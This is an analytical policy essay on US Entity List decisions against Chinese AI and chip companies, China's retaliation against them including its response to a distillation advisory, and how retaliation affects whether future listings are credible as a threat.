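The committee's approval had no effect because the Commerce Department didn't publish the names. A majority of agencies can vote to list a company over Commerce's objection, but the listing isn't binding until Commerce's own bureau issues a Federal Register notice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar complaint about Megaspeed, saying that the Treasury, Defense and State Departments all favoured restrictions but only Commerce could impose them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*).

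Reuters' sources blamed the pause on diplomacy. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had reportedly avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared escalation. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* reports that Trump later defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over Megaspeed by saying that Lutnick was being careful not to upset China.

Some of the pause may be due to fear of China, and some may have happened because BIS was struggling to issue rules of any kind. It stopped listing companies in any country, including Turkey, which had nine entries in the October 2025 rule. It had also failed to publish a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule more than a year after promising one.

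DeepSeek and CXMT were still off the list when additions resumed. On November 23, Reuters described both as held off, and neither is among the seven companies that BIS named that day. Nobody has published the names of all the other companies in the Chinese group, so it is harder to tell whether any of them has been listed. All seven new entries are in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, so few, if any, are likely to come from that group.

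Bot Mutiny cites a CNBC report that one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is a subsidiary of the large Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights.

### How did China answer the distillation advisory?

China's commerce ministry replied within days to the September 2026 advisory on distillation. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a normal technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States took action against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of stopping distillation.

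China was in effect warning Washington not to turn the accusation into a penalty. Its threat was conditional, and the advisory didn't clearly meet the ministry's condition because it restricted nobody. An Entity listing for distillation would meet it.

It is unclear whether any countermeasure followed. The closest to one is a rule from October 2026. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that China would require exporters to register before selling 40 more products abroad, in fields including AI, biotechnology and solar power. But biotechnology and solar power have nothing to do with distillation, so the rule probably had a broader purpose, perhaps to keep China's advanced technology at home or to give it more to bargain with.

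The statement that threatened countermeasures also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and that China was willing to discuss the subject constructively. The accusation does not seem to have ended the dialogue. Axios reported that the United States announced the dialogue after a summit in September, along with a channel for AI incidents, and the two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

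An actual listing might have been harder to overlook. If BIS listed Moonshot, Beijing could postpone the dialogue and lose little, and American officials who valued the incident channel would then have a reason to oppose the next listing. The dialogue also gives the two governments somewhere to discuss distillation before either acts, though there is no public evidence so far that it has changed any company's behaviour.

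### Does retaliation make future listings less credible?

A company that sees Washington back down may conclude that it can ignore the threat of a listing. In the earlier example, a company had reason to give up conduct worth $15 million because the conduct added 30 percentage points to the chance of a $100 million loss, an expected cost of $30 million. If officials publish only a quarter of the listings they approve, the conduct adds 7.5 points. Its expected cost falls to $7.5 million, which is less than the conduct is worth, so the company has reason to continue.

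In this example, the threat works only if officials publish more than half of the listings they approve. Between October 2025 and June 2026, they published none. Any company could notice this by reading the Federal Register, which is public.

The threat of retaliation also gives the most protection to the companies Beijing values most. If officials expect China to react strongly to a listing of DeepSeek, but hardly at all to a listing of a small chip trader, DeepSeek has less to fear. A policy meant to slow frontier AI should put more pressure on DeepSeek than on the trader. The pause protected small traders as well.

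Defenders of restraint can reply that a listing can also be traded for concessions. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China suspended its rare-earth controls for a year. Whether this was a good trade for the United States depends on why China imposed those controls. If China was responding to the rule, the United States only got back what it had lost by issuing it. If China would have imposed the controls anyway, the rule gave the United States something useful to trade. The rule was probably part of the reason for the controls, but it at least gave Washington a concession it could make with little loss.

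The withheld listings could be useful in the same way. The government can tell Beijing that it has approved DeepSeek's listing and will publish it if relations get worse. A Chinese expert quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) said the restraint was a "positive signal" if the report was true. But there is no sign that China offered anything specific in return.

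Using listings as bargaining chips with Beijing also weakens their effect on the companies themselves. If the decision to list DeepSeek depends on trade in soybeans and rare earths, DeepSeek can't stay off the list by behaving better. A listing can't be fully effective as both a threat to a company and a bargaining tool, because the threat works best when listing depends on the company's conduct, while bargaining requires it to depend on Beijing's.

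Critics of the pause argue that restraint also has drawbacks. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Reuters that "you've got to keep whacking the moles", because buyers keep setting up new companies. One of Reuters' sources said that in 2025 officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but BIS listed none of them. Another source said that listing little-known companies was especially important, since American suppliers may not know what those companies do.

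An out-of-date list also makes enforcement harder. Koren and Spicher found that six of the seven American export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 stemmed from Entity List violations. Exporters who sell to an unlisted front company are much harder to prosecute, because the government must prove they knew whom the company was buying for. Nobody has measured how many chips or other goods got through during the pause, so we can't tell whether avoiding retaliation was worth it. BIS didn't try listing only small traders, which might have kept most of the benefit with less diplomatic damage.

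The Megaspeed listing shows that BIS can resume adding companies, though only under unusual pressure. A scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had put the company on front pages. Bessent was publicly blaming Lutnick, and Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a law that would have forced Commerce to decide on Megaspeed within 30 days. BIS then listed companies in Southeast Asia but still did not list DeepSeek. A Chinese developer would learn little from this about its own chances of being listed.

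The rule on rented chips is better evidence that the fear of retaliation has limits. Washington issued it in November 2026, about a week after the two governments extended their suspensions, and it probably harms Chinese developers more than the Megaspeed listing does. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule's contents. American restrictions on China may therefore still be credible even if BIS listings are less so.

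### What goes with stronger retaliation?

The table also covers the Pentagon's Section 1260H list and the Department of Homeland Security's forced-labour list. The latter bars imports from named companies unless the importer can prove the goods were made without forced labour.

| American measure | Chinese companies involved | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List additions and new country-wide chip controls, December 2, 2024 | More than 100 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day |
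| Entity List additions, September 12, 2025 | 23 | Opened two trade investigations into American chips and chip policy the next day |
| Affiliates rule, September 29, 2025 | About 20,000 | Announced rare-earth controls on October 9, partly for other reasons |
| Section 1260H additions, June 8, 2026 | List grew by 54 | Restricted exports to 10 American companies and government purchases from 46 on June 22 |
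| Forced-labour additions, July 31, 2026 | 43 | Announced a package of measures on August 5, partly for other reasons |
| Distillation advisory, September 2026 | 6 | Protested and threatened countermeasures |
| Forced-labour additions, October 2026 | 3 | Protested and promised "necessary measures" |

China seems to retaliate more strongly when a measure covers more companies. It answered the two smallest measures mainly with words. *China firmly opposes U.S. blacklisting of Chinese firms* (Xiong, 2026) reports this for the three October additions. China took its most severe step after the affiliates rule, which covered far more companies than any other measure. But the pattern is weak, since China responded overnight to the 23 additions of September 2025 and took two weeks to respond to the 54 of June 2026. The advisory, unlike the other measures, also imposed no restrictions.

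The size of the listed companies seems to matter less than one might expect. Shi's *How will the Pentagon's expanded blacklist of Chinese firms affect Xi's US visit?* (2026) reports that the June additions, which took the list from 134 companies to 188, included Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Beijing's response was still fairly narrow. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) names several makers of drones and military equipment, along with MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths. In Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop wrongdoings of adding Chinese firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that all the companies were military-related.

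The form of the American measure may better predict how China retaliates. China answered the Pentagon's procurement list with a procurement ban, and a list of named companies with a similar list. It answered broad measures, such as the affiliates rule and the chip controls of December 2024, by restricting whole categories of material. If this pattern is real, BIS could list one or two AI developers and expect China to restrict one or two American companies rather than the global supply of magnets. But this is a guess based on a few cases, and DeepSeek might be an exception because the Chinese public is so proud of it.

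Timing is the hardest feature to judge. The Department of Homeland Security announced its 43 additions one day after a video call between the two countries' trade negotiators. *US adds 43 more Chinese companies to import ban list* (2026) describes them as the largest single increase in the list's history. The ministry complained specifically about the timing, and China responded within a week. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) lists drone-related export controls, an investigation into imported office printers and penalties for six American organisations, among other measures. But China was also responding to a series of restrictions by the US telecommunications regulator, so the additions can't explain all of these measures.

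The ministry made a similar complaint in June. People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. listing certain Chinese firms as "military companies"* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who accused Washington of ignoring what the two leaders had agreed in Beijing a month earlier. The ministry then waited nine days before announcing any measures, perhaps because Xi was due to visit the United States. An upcoming summit could make China's response milder, since Beijing also wants the meeting to succeed, but in October 2025 one seems to have had the opposite effect. With eight rounds of trade talks and several summits in less than two years, almost any listing would fall shortly before or after a meeting.

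Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of these features, and in at least three of them China was responding to something else as well. American officials also consider retaliation when they choose what to list. If they hold back the names that would anger Beijing most, the retaliation we observe will be milder than what those names would have provoked. Listing DeepSeek just before a summit would be a much better test, but officials have avoided it because of the risk of retaliation.
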